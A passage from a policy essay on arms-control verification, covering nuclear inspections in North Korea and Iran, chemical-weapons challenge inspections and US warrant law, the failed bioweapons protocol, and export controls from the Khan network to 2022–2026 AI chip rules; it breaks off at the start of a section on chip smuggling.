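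American satellite photographs also showed two places where North Korea appeared to be hiding nuclear waste. The IAEA demanded a special inspection of both in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council within weeks, but the Council only called on the country to reconsider. A deal with the United States froze the Yongbyon plants from 1994 until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, again announced its withdrawal from the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors have not worked in the country since 2009, although the IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists readiness to return as one of the agency's tasks.

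Inspectors found North Korea's false declaration in less than a year, using traditional access and good chemical analysis, before the Additional Protocol existed. More intrusive inspections might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had, but other governments already knew that it was cheating and could not agree on how to stop it.

### Iran: from close monitoring to almost none

Iran's case is harder to classify. An exile group, not the IAEA, publicly exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Inspectors later gained very detailed access, especially under the 2015 nuclear deal. After the United States abandoned the deal, Iran cut back its cooperation, and in February 2021 it stopped applying its Additional Protocol. It also ended access to the workshops that make centrifuges, so the IAEA no longer knows how many centrifuges Iran has. Inspectors could still measure the enriched uranium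 at declared plants, and they verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%.

Meanwhile, inspectors had found traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board ruled that Iran's failure to cooperate over these sites breached its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

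Inspectors have not seen the bombed sites since the attacks. In November 2025 the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the uranium there, and that a check it would normally make within a month was long overdue. It has watched the sites through commercial satellite images, which showed vehicles moving regularly around the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the attacks. The inspectors' first visit was due on the day the bombing began, and they still don't know the plant's exact location, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

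Access to undamaged sites has also shrunk. In autumn 2025 inspectors visited several facilities in Tehran and the Bushehr power station, under an agreement reached in Cairo that September. Iran declared that agreement over in November. The IAEA stopped its work again after new American and Israeli attacks in February 2026, then inspected Bushehr in early June. It carried out no inspections during the summer reporting period, as the European Union complained in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026). In autumn 2026 it inspected only Bushehr.

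Iran blames its enemies. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Najafi (2026), argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that safe access to the bombed facilities is "materially impossible," and that treaty law excuses a state from duties it cannot perform. He pointed out that the IAEA itself left for safety reasons. Iranian state media outlet PressTV reported in *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) that Iran's nuclear chief wants an agreed protocol for inspections in wartime before anyone enters the damaged sites.

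The other complaint is that information from inspections could help an attacker. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that Iran had written to the IAEA about confidentiality after the United States offered up to \$20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran told the IAEA's board in November that pressing for immediate inspections looked like an attempt to gather intelligence for another attack.

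The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied at the same meeting that no technical obstacle prevents inspections from resuming, and accused Iran of "stonewalling," as Dunya News' *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported. The IAEA maintains that a state may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. It also says that attacks on nuclear facilities are never acceptable, that the Cairo procedures took account of Iran's concerns, and that its inspectors could resume work at short notice. It has suggested that Iran start with gradual, technical steps.

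Iran's safety argument is reasonable for a bombed tunnel during a war. It is much weaker for facilities that the 2025 strikes missed, and it doesn't explain why Iran has never sent the required written report on its enriched uranium, which it could do without letting inspectors in. Iran might answer that a report giving the uranium's location could be used to choose targets. The IAEA's board has 35 members, including the United States, and the agency's confidential reports sometimes leak. The Associated Press based its article on one. A state at war with a board member therefore has some reason to worry, though none of this proves that inspectors' data guided any strike.

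The two sides also disagree about what counts as a breach. Najafi stressed that the IAEA has never reported the diversion of "even 'one gram'" of material and argued that a finding of non-compliance needs credible evidence. The board relied on a different part of Iran's agreement, which lets it act when the IAEA cannot verify that there has been no diversion. This puts the burden of proof on the party under inspection. That burden seems fair for a state that promised to account for its uranium, but few people would accept it in investigations of private individuals.

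### Detecting and enforcing

After finding Iran in breach, the board put off reporting the matter to the Security Council at five meetings, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany. The four governments praised the inspectors and told the board it was time to do its own job. The board voted 23 to 3 for a referral on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after its original finding, with Russia, China and Niger voting against.

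Iran's referral to the UN Security Council was its first in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The 2006 referral led to a series of UN sanctions. This time Russia and China oppose the decision and can veto any action, so a response is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

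Safeguards failed to detect Iraq's programme, and the remedy was wider access and better information. In North Korea, and largely in Iran since 2003, inspectors detected enough to raise the alarm. The failure was in how governments responded, which more monitoring would have done little to change. Critics who doubt that such regimes work well enough to be worth having will overestimate how much surveillance a working regime needs if they count every failure as a gap in surveillance.

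The attacks on Iran were partly meant to achieve by force what inspections and sanctions had not. They destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but ended the checks that had tracked the uranium. In June 2026 the IAEA reported that it could give no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile.

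## How chemical weapons inspectors enter private plants

Nuclear inspectors deal mostly with states and licensed operators. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, affects more ordinary businesses, because companies make ink, plastics and insecticides from some of the same chemicals that go into poison gas. Inspectors therefore have to enter private plants whose owners have probably done nothing wrong and, in many countries, have a constitutional right to object.

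### What companies declare

The convention bans any toxic chemical made or kept as a weapon, even one invented after the text was written. Declarations and routine inspections cover only the chemicals on three lists, called schedules, and a catch-all category of other organic (carbon-based) chemicals.

| Category | Example | Peaceful uses | Who declares production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Very few, mainly research and medicine | Almost all producers, except laboratories making under 100 grams a year |
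| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Ink for pens | Plants above a threshold of 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a gas used in the First World War | Plastics and pesticides, in very large quantities | Plants making more than 30 tonnes a year |
| Other organic chemicals | Most carbon compounds | Too many to list | Plants making more than 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

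The threshold in the last row is lower because a plant that already handles phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine could switch to making weapons more easily. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur.

Governments collect the figures from companies and send them to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year. They also forecast the coming year's work with scheduled chemicals. The OPCW then uses neutral criteria to choose plants for routine inspection. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals, software picks sites at random, with weights that spread visits fairly between countries and reflect what the OPCW knows about each site. Inspectors check that the plant is doing what its owner declared and sometimes take samples.

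The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections worldwide for 2025. By early October it had carried out 154 of them in 37 countries, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

### A year of routine inspections in Britain

British law requires companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to report what they do and to let inspectors in. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) puts the number of organisations in contact with the national authority at about 350. Most only had to fill in forms. Britain collects reports on Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals in any quantity, and in 2025, 253 organisations reported amounts too small for a full declaration. Another 66 declared large-scale production of other organic chemicals, nine made full declarations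 for Schedule 2, and none did for Schedule 3.

Britain received five inspections that year. Three were at industrial sites making unscheduled organic chemicals, and one of these included sampling and analysis. The other two were at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory, where inspectors visited a small Schedule 1 facility and a site for storing and destroying old chemical weapons. None of the five left any issues unresolved.

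At three visits a year among 66 organisations, the average large producer of organic chemicals would see an inspector about once in 22 years. That is a light burden, and it falls on companies instead of the public. But routine inspections deter cheating mainly through the chance of a visit, and that chance is small. Someone making weapons at a site that never declared anything would not be selected for a routine inspection at all.

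### Challenge inspections

The convention covers undeclared sites through challenge inspections. Any member state can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, as long as it explains its suspicion. The request goes to the OPCW's director-general and its Executive Council, which has 41 elected member states. The treaty text published by the OPCW gives the council 12 hours to stop an inspection that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Stopping one takes three-quarters of all council members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If the council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead, whereas in the UN Security Council one permanent member can block action.

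The deadlines come from the treaty annex reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

| Step | Deadline at an undeclared site |
|---|---|
| The OPCW tells the state which site it will inspect | At least 12 hours before inspectors reach the country |
| The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after they arrive |
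| Inspectors reach the site's perimeter | 36 hours after they arrive |
| The two sides stop arguing about where the perimeter runs | 72 hours after inspectors reach it |
| Inspectors get inside | 108 hours after they arrive |
| The inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more |

A state that uses all the time allowed can keep inspectors outside for four and a half days after they land, or five days after the minimum notice. Declared industrial plants have much less time, because inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours and can go in after a briefing of at most three hours.

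While they wait, inspectors can photograph and search vehicles leaving the site, and take air, soil and waste-water samples around the outside. They may not search people or personal cars. This protects employees but leaves a gap, because modern chemical weapons can fit inside a suitcase (Hersey and Ventura, 1998, *Challenging Challenge Inspections*). Removing the traces of a whole production line in five days would be much harder.

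Once inspectors are inside, managed access limits what they learn. The host can remove sensitive papers from offices and restrict chemical analysis to whether a sample contains listed chemicals or their breakdown products, so that the analysis doesn't reveal the recipe of a commercial product. Where a site has many sensitive buildings, the host can ask inspectors to choose a given number to enter. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to an area.

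As in nuclear inspections, the host must then settle the suspicion in some other way. For example, it might partly uncover a machine it has covered, or let an inspector look into a closed room from the doorway. Inspectors should begin with the least intrusive method that could work, collect only facts relevant to the alleged breach, and discard any that turn out to be irrelevant.

No member has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nobody therefore knows how well this would work under pressure. Members have preferred improvised missions, including to Syria, Ukraine, Britain and Germany, often at the invitation of the country concerned. Some have also neglected the practical arrangements for challenge inspections. Of 193 members, 51 had not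 named an entry point for inspectors, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies inspectors could use.

The likely reasons are political. A state that demands an inspection has to reveal some of what it knows, and it will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. The accused state might also retaliate with a demand of its own. The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but these inspections are the most intrusive power in the convention, and their safeguards for civil liberties remain untested.

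### Consent, then a warrant

The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant based on probable cause, meaning good reason to believe they will find evidence of a crime. For regulatory inspections, an administrative warrant like the one for nuclear sites is usually enough, under a rule the Supreme Court set in 1967.

Courts give even less protection to "closely regulated" industries, whose owners can expect little privacy. In 1987 the Supreme Court relied on this doctrine to uphold a warrantless search of a New York junkyard. But in 2015 the court refused to extend the doctrine to hotels, and counted only four industries that had qualified: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards.

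Richard Shiffrin, a senior government lawyer, explained to a Senate subcommittee how chemical inspections would fit these rules. His statement, published as the US Department of Justice's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), describes three steps:

1. The government asks the owner for consent. Shiffrin expected most owners to give it, partly because the chemical industry supported the convention.
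2. If the owner of a declared plant refuses, the government seeks an administrative warrant. It doesn't need evidence of wrongdoing, because the plant's declaration has already made it subject to inspection.
3. If the owner of an undeclared site refuses a challenge inspection, the government may need a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.

Shiffrin argued that chemical companies expect less privacy because several environmental laws already regulate them heavily. But he promised a warrant whenever an owner refused, except in emergencies, so his argument doesn't require chemical manufacturing to count as an industry that can be inspected without a warrant, as junkyards and mines can. The 2015 ruling therefore barely weakens his argument. The ruling would be a bigger obstacle for a government that wanted to inspect a newly regulated industry,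 such as AI, without warrants.

Sometimes a foreign government's suspicion won't amount to probable cause, and then the search can't go ahead. The treaty's drafters allowed for this by requiring a state to give the greatest possible access "taking into account any constitutional obligations it may have" on property rights and searches. Shiffrin concluded that the United States would remain in full compliance even if its constitution blocked an inspection. However, a state may not use the clause to hide a violation, and it must still resolve the suspicion by other means.

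Under the scheme Shiffrin described, before a judge issued an administrative warrant, the government would have to swear that the treaty was in force, that the site was subject to this type of inspection, that officials had followed the procedures, and that the inspection would be reasonable and stay within its limits. The warrant would then specify the inspection's purpose, the place, the items and areas open to inspectors, the start and end times, and the people representing the OPCW and the US government.

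Unless the convention required it, inspectors would not have access to financial and pricing data, personnel files, research, patents, most sales and marketing data, or records kept for environmental or workplace-safety rules.

### What Congress added

Congress strengthened several of these protections when it passed the implementing law in 1998. Govinfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* lets an owner withhold consent "for any reason or no reason." The government must then get an administrative warrant for a routine inspection, or a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection. Shiffrin had thought an administrative warrant would be enough for a challenge inspection of a declared plant. To get a warrant for a routine inspection of a plant making Schedule 3 or other organic chemicals, the government must also show that the inspection would not bring the number at such plants nationwide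 above 20 that year.

The law is also meant to keep inspections from serving other purposes. The text on govinfo bars employees of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies from joining the team, so those regulators can't use the visit to conduct their own inspection. The company does have to admit a criminal investigator, because an FBI agent must accompany each team except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. No sample collected under the law may go to a laboratory outside the United States.

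The most controversial provision lets the president refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection could threaten national security. The treaty lets a host country protect national security through managed access, but it contains no general right to refuse an inspection. If every member claimed the same power, challenge inspections would be voluntary wherever they mattered most. The United States also accepted intrusive nuclear safeguards while reserving a way to avoid them.

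### Hersey and Ventura's objection

Hersey and Ventura, two lawyers writing before Congress passed the final law, argued that challenge inspections were unconstitutional. Inspectors could in principle demand entry to almost any private business or home. The 1997 bill they examined required judges to issue a warrant once the government swore that the treaty applied and that officials had followed the procedures. It didn't require evidence of a violation, and it barred courts from issuing injunctions to stop an inspection. Owners who refused entry faced fines of up to \$50,000 a day.

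Hersey and Ventura also thought the constitutional clause would be useless in practice. If the United States asked to inspect an Iranian site and Iran refused, citing the owner's rights, American officials would assume Iran was hiding something. Other countries would assume the same about the United States if it refused an inspection. Hersey and Ventura concluded that the US government would have to choose between violating its citizens' rights and wrecking confidence in the treaty.

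The two lawyers and the Justice Department disagreed less about the Constitution than it appears. Shiffrin accepted that inspecting an undeclared site might require probable cause, and that the government might not have probable cause. The 1998 law then removed most of the legal problem by requiring a criminal warrant for every challenge inspection without consent. Its warrant section does not ban injunctions, although judges normally hear warrant applications without the owner present.

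The political problem is harder to dismiss. Requiring probable cause protects owners but makes a blocked inspection more likely, and foreign governments may not care whether an American judge or general kept the inspectors out. A state denying access could still offer more than its word, contrary to what Hersey and Ventura say. It could allow partial access or a view through a doorway, and samples taken outside the perimeter might reveal a nerve agent or its breakdown products. These alternatives wouldn't satisfy a determined accuser, but they are better than nothing.

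Experience hasn't settled the argument. Hersey and Ventura cited an estimate of 120 challenge inspections a year worldwide, but there have been none, so neither the feared invasions of privacy nor the diplomatic crises have happened.

### Syria's false declaration

By August 2025, states had destroyed or converted all 97 of the weapons factories they had declared under the convention, according to UNIDIR (2026), and the last declared stockpile was gone by 2023. The convention's worst failures have involved weapons that states didn't declare.

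Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in autumn 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people at Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Other countries destroyed the chemicals Syria declared and shipped abroad, and the OPCW verified the destruction of 27 declared weapons factories. But inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration. They have raised 26 issues and resolved only seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions.

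Syria kept using chemical weapons. In July 2020, after investigators blamed its air force for attacks in March 2017, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare everything it still had. Syria did not comply, and members suspended its voting rights in April 2021, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours tougher enforcement.

After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, Syria's new authorities opened sites, handed over boxes of documents and, as the OPCW (2026) noted, accepted for the first time the work of the team that identifies who used chemical weapons. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW now suspects that over 100 more may have been involved in its chemical weapons programme. Inspectors had visited more than 20 locations by May 2026, when they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found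 in Syria* (2026) reported that some were of the type used at Ghouta.

OPCW teams verified Syria's destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) described this as the first such effort since 2014. In late November, Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile, according to Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (2026), written for the state news agency. The work is far from finished, and the Syrian army is still investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo.

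For over a decade, inspectors could tell that Syria's declaration was wrong but couldn't find what was missing. They were working in a civil war, under a government that deceived them and had Russia's protection on the Security Council. They didn't lack legal powers, since the council had ordered Syria in 2013 to give them unfettered access to any site.

### Novichok and the limits of lists

The Soviet Union began secretly developing the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s, and Russia never declared them. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile of nearly 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, someone used a Novichok agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle containing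 the poison. In 2020 doctors in Berlin treated the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny for poisoning with another Novichok agent. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks.

The Chemical Weapons Convention always banned the use of Novichok nerve agents as weapons, but its members didn't add them to Schedule 1 until 2019. Listing them earlier might have made little difference, because an assassin needs far less than industrial declarations could reveal, and a state laboratory can make that amount in secret. After the Skripal and Navalny poisonings, Britain and Germany asked the OPCW to confirm which poison was used, and it did, but no member demanded a challenge inspection in Russia.

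The consequences for Russia within the OPCW have been mild. It lost its Executive Council seat for the first time in 2023, but FDD (2024) complained that members still hadn't held Russia accountable for violating the convention. Britain accused Russia of "habitual use of prohibited chemicals" in its *Statement to the 111th session of the executive council of the OPCW*. OPCW teams have confirmed the presence of CS, a riot-control agent banned in warfare, on the battlefield in Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine each accuse the other of using chemical weapons.

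### The biological protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared laboratories and factories, and investigations of suspected breaches. They had a nearly complete draft by the spring of 2001. That July the United States rejected it and said further changes to the text would not help. The other negotiators decided not to continue without the Americans.

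American drug companies lobbied hard against routine visits, which could expose trade secrets. A biotechnology company's most valuable asset may be a strain of microbe or the exact conditions in which it grows, and a single stolen sample could give a competitor both the strain and years of research. There was also a security objection, that visits to biodefence laboratories could reveal research on how attacks might work and where a country's defences are weak. Some critics suspected that the United States also had embarrassing work to hide. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed several secret American biodefence projects, including one that built a model of a Soviet germ bomb.

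American officials also argued that the protocol wouldn't catch cheats. Vaccine factories and weapons programmes can use the same equipment, and a small sample of a germ can grow into a large stock within days, so inspectors can't look for tonnes of material as they do with chemical weapons. Supporters replied that managed access already protected secrets in chemical plants, and that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier. But the American objections were hard to satisfy together, because visits thorough enough to catch a hidden weapons programme would have exposed more of the secrets that companies and biodefence laboratories wanted to protect.

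## How export controls license goods, knowledge and people

Export controls are meant to stop a country from acquiring dangerous equipment by making sellers get a government licence, whereas nuclear and chemical inspectors check what a country already has. The controls rarely require an inspector to enter a factory, so they look less intrusive than the nuclear and chemical treaties. But people can export knowledge as well as goods, and a government that licenses knowledge ends up regulating publications, conversations and who may work in which laboratory.

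### How a licence works

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use exports, while the State Department licenses weapons under stricter rules. A company that wants to ship a machine abroad looks it up on a control list, which describes goods by their technical characteristics. A machine tool may need a licence only if it cuts more precisely than a stated limit. The company then checks the destination, since the same tool might need a licence for China but not for Canada. It also screens the buyer against government blacklists and asks what the tool is for. If the sale needs a licence, officials from several departments review the application. BIS handled around 40,000 applications a year in the early 2020s.

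No list can include everything a weapons programme might buy, so there are also catch-all rules. An exporter who knows that a customer will use an ordinary pump to make nerve gas needs a licence for the pump, even though it isn't listed. Ignoring obvious warning signs counts as knowing. One warning sign BIS gives is a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers. Western governments adopted most of these rules in the early 1990s, after learning how much unlisted equipment their companies had sold to Iraq.

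Officials sometimes visit buyers after delivery to see whether the goods are where they should be. This is the weakest step, because American officials have no right to enter a foreign company's premises, and in China they need the government's consent. To press governments to allow visits, BIS announced in October 2022 that it would put a company on a warning list if its government blocked a visit for 60 days, and that after another 60 days it could cut the company off from American technology.

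Exporters have little protection against bad licensing decisions. A company can appeal a refused licence within the Commerce Department, but the 2018 export control law exempts most of these decisions from ordinary review by the courts. The owner of an American chemical plant has more protection than most exporters, because the owner can insist on a judge's approval before inspectors enter.

### Four groups without inspectors

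Export controls don't work if a buyer can get the same machine from another country, so the main supplier countries coordinate their control lists through four groups.

| Group | Founded | What it covers | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1970s | Nuclear material and equipment | India's 1974 nuclear test |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemical and biological weapons ingredients and equipment | Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran |
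| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles, drones and their parts | The spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and other dual-use goods | The end of the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc |

Members of these groups agree on common lists and tell one another about some of the licences they refuse, but the groups are not treaty organisations, and each country decides for itself what to license. Member governments prefer this to a treaty because they can update a list without ratifying anything, and because a treaty open to everyone would give a vote to the countries they want to keep the goods from. Many developing countries consider the groups cartels because the countries being denied goods have no vote. The groups have no inspectors because members have promised only to control their own sales, and the buyers have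 promised the groups nothing.

The four informal export control groups decide by consensus. Russia belongs to all of them except the Australia Group, so it can block new entries on the other three lists. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, several Western countries have added their own controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment.

### Licensing a conversation

Suppose an engineer in Texas explains a controlled manufacturing process to an Iranian colleague in the same office. Under American law this is a "deemed export" to Iran, and the employer needs a licence for it. The rule also applies if the colleague learns about the process by reading a document or looking at equipment. It doesn't apply to colleagues who have permanent residence or asylum in the United States.

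In 2008 a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, partly for giving a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to data from an Air Force drone project. He received a four-year prison sentence. Employers can also face legal claims for being too cautious. General Motors paid \$365,000 in 2023 to settle Justice Department claims that its export checks discriminated against non-citizens.

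The main protection is an exemption for published information and for fundamental research, meaning research whose results the scientists are free to publish. It follows a 1985 directive from President Reagan that the government should generally restrict research only by classifying it. A university loses the exemption for a project if it lets a sponsor block publication. The deemed-export rule comes closer than any other part of the system to monitoring individuals, and it sorts them by nationality even when they aren't suspected of wrongdoing. But it applies to people with access to particular technologies, and it leaves most of science open.

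### Encryption and Bernstein's case

Until the end of 1996, the United States classed most strong encryption software as a munition. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it, and American intelligence agencies did not want foreign governments to have it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written a short encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the method. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995.

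The State Department allowed the export of a textbook containing printed encryption code but refused permission for a disk with the same code. In 1997 supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, printed its source code as a set of books, took them to Europe legally and scanned the pages.

A district court ruled for Bernstein in 1996, holding that source code is speech. Encryption was then about to move to the Commerce Department's list, but the new rules still required a licence to put code on the internet. In May 1999 two of three judges on a federal appeals court panel found those rules unconstitutional too. They called the scheme a prior restraint, meaning a rule that requires people to get official permission before they speak. They objected partly to its procedures, which gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for finishing an appeal, and did not let applicants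 challenge a refusal in court. The panel stressed that it was not treating all software as speech.

That September, the appeals court agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules, and the case went back to the district court. It ended in 2003, after government lawyers said they would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work. A different appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but it didn't strike down the controls.

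The lawsuit put pressure on the government, but commercial reasons probably mattered more. Online shopping and banking needed strong encryption, and American companies were losing sales to foreign competitors that could offer it. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. Many members of Congress supported a bill to end most of the controls. From January 2000, anyone could publish encryption source code online after emailing the government a notice, and companies could export most consumer products after a single review.

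### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of Urenco's suppliers. Pakistan's buyers then went to the same suppliers, and many of their purchases were legal. They often ordered parts instead of whole machines, because the control lists of the time covered complete centrifuges but left out many components. A Dutch company sold them thousands of hardened-steel tubes, and Swiss companies supplied vacuum valves and equipment for handling uranium gas.

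From about 1987, Khan's network sold as well as bought. Its customers were Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya ordered enough parts for 10,000 centrifuges. A Malaysian factory made some of these parts, supposedly for the oil and gas industry, and workshops in Turkey and South Africa made others. Trading companies in Dubai hid the final destination. Even if the law in one of these countries required an official to check a shipment, the official would have seen only ordinary metal parts.

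American and British intelligence agencies had informants inside Khan's network by the early 2000s. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to an Italian port, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

Licensing didn't expose the network in nearly three decades of buying parts and about 16 years of selling them. This is strong evidence against the claim that export controls work well on their own. But the failures came mostly from gaps in the control lists and between countries' controls, and public accounts credit the discovery to informants and spying on particular suspects. In April 2004 the UN Security Council required every country to have export controls on materials for weapons of mass destruction.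 Neither the discovery nor the new controls required monitoring the general public.

### AI chips since 2022

Supporters of controls on AI chips argue that advanced AI needs a great deal of compute, that American companies design most of the best chips, and that China could use those chips for military planning, intelligence analysis or autonomous weapons. In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences to send China chips above certain performance limits, as well as the machines that make advanced chips. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories, so the controls covered people's work as well as goods. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, soon began selling versions in China that fell just below the limits.

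A year later BIS redrew them. It also extended the licence requirement to all 22 countries under an American arms embargo, plus Macau, with a presumption of denial, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. Companies headquartered in those places needed a licence wherever their data centres were.

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS went much further with its "AI Diffusion Rule", which required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions for close allies, and limited how many chips most other countries could buy. The rule also created the first controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Two days before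 that deadline, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, calling it too bureaucratic and harmful to relations with other countries.

Some exporters seem to have concluded that Chinese companies' foreign data centres could now buy chips without a licence. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance that the 2023 licence requirement still applied. But it let data centres that had already received chips without a valid licence keep using them for the time being, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026).

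Policy on direct sales to China has also changed repeatedly. The administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher explained in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). In January 2026 it agreed to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), limits a company's shipments of a given chip to China to half the number it ships to American customers. An independent laboratory has to test every shipment, and buyers have to check the identity of anyone who uses the chips remotely.

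By 11 May BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what the two chipmakers had requested. The buyers include Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, all of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*). The head of BIS had pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

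China also kept many of the chips from reaching their users. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

That month BIS also moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) describes the interim rule, which takes effect in February 2027. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that no further restrictions on older chips were needed. Congressional leaders disagree, and have agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has not yet passed. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, summarises them:

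- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Japan.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track the location or inventory of advanced chips they send abroad.

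Both sides of the argument over sales can find support in this record. Nvidia and its allies have long argued that selling chips to China keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found no sign of that. They conclude that H200 sales ease Chinese developers' shortage of compute in the short term but don't appear to change China's drive to build its own chips. But that drive also limits how long the controls can work. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will get around any single point of control, and whether chips are a sufficient one is a separate question.

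### Smuggling

Smugglers may have taken more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate cited in Tavenner's interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). The interviewee, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that such estimates are very uncertain because they are based on known schemes and a guess at how many remain hidden. The true total would be double the known amount if half of all smuggling were hidden, but ten times the known amount if 90% were.

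The known cases are large:

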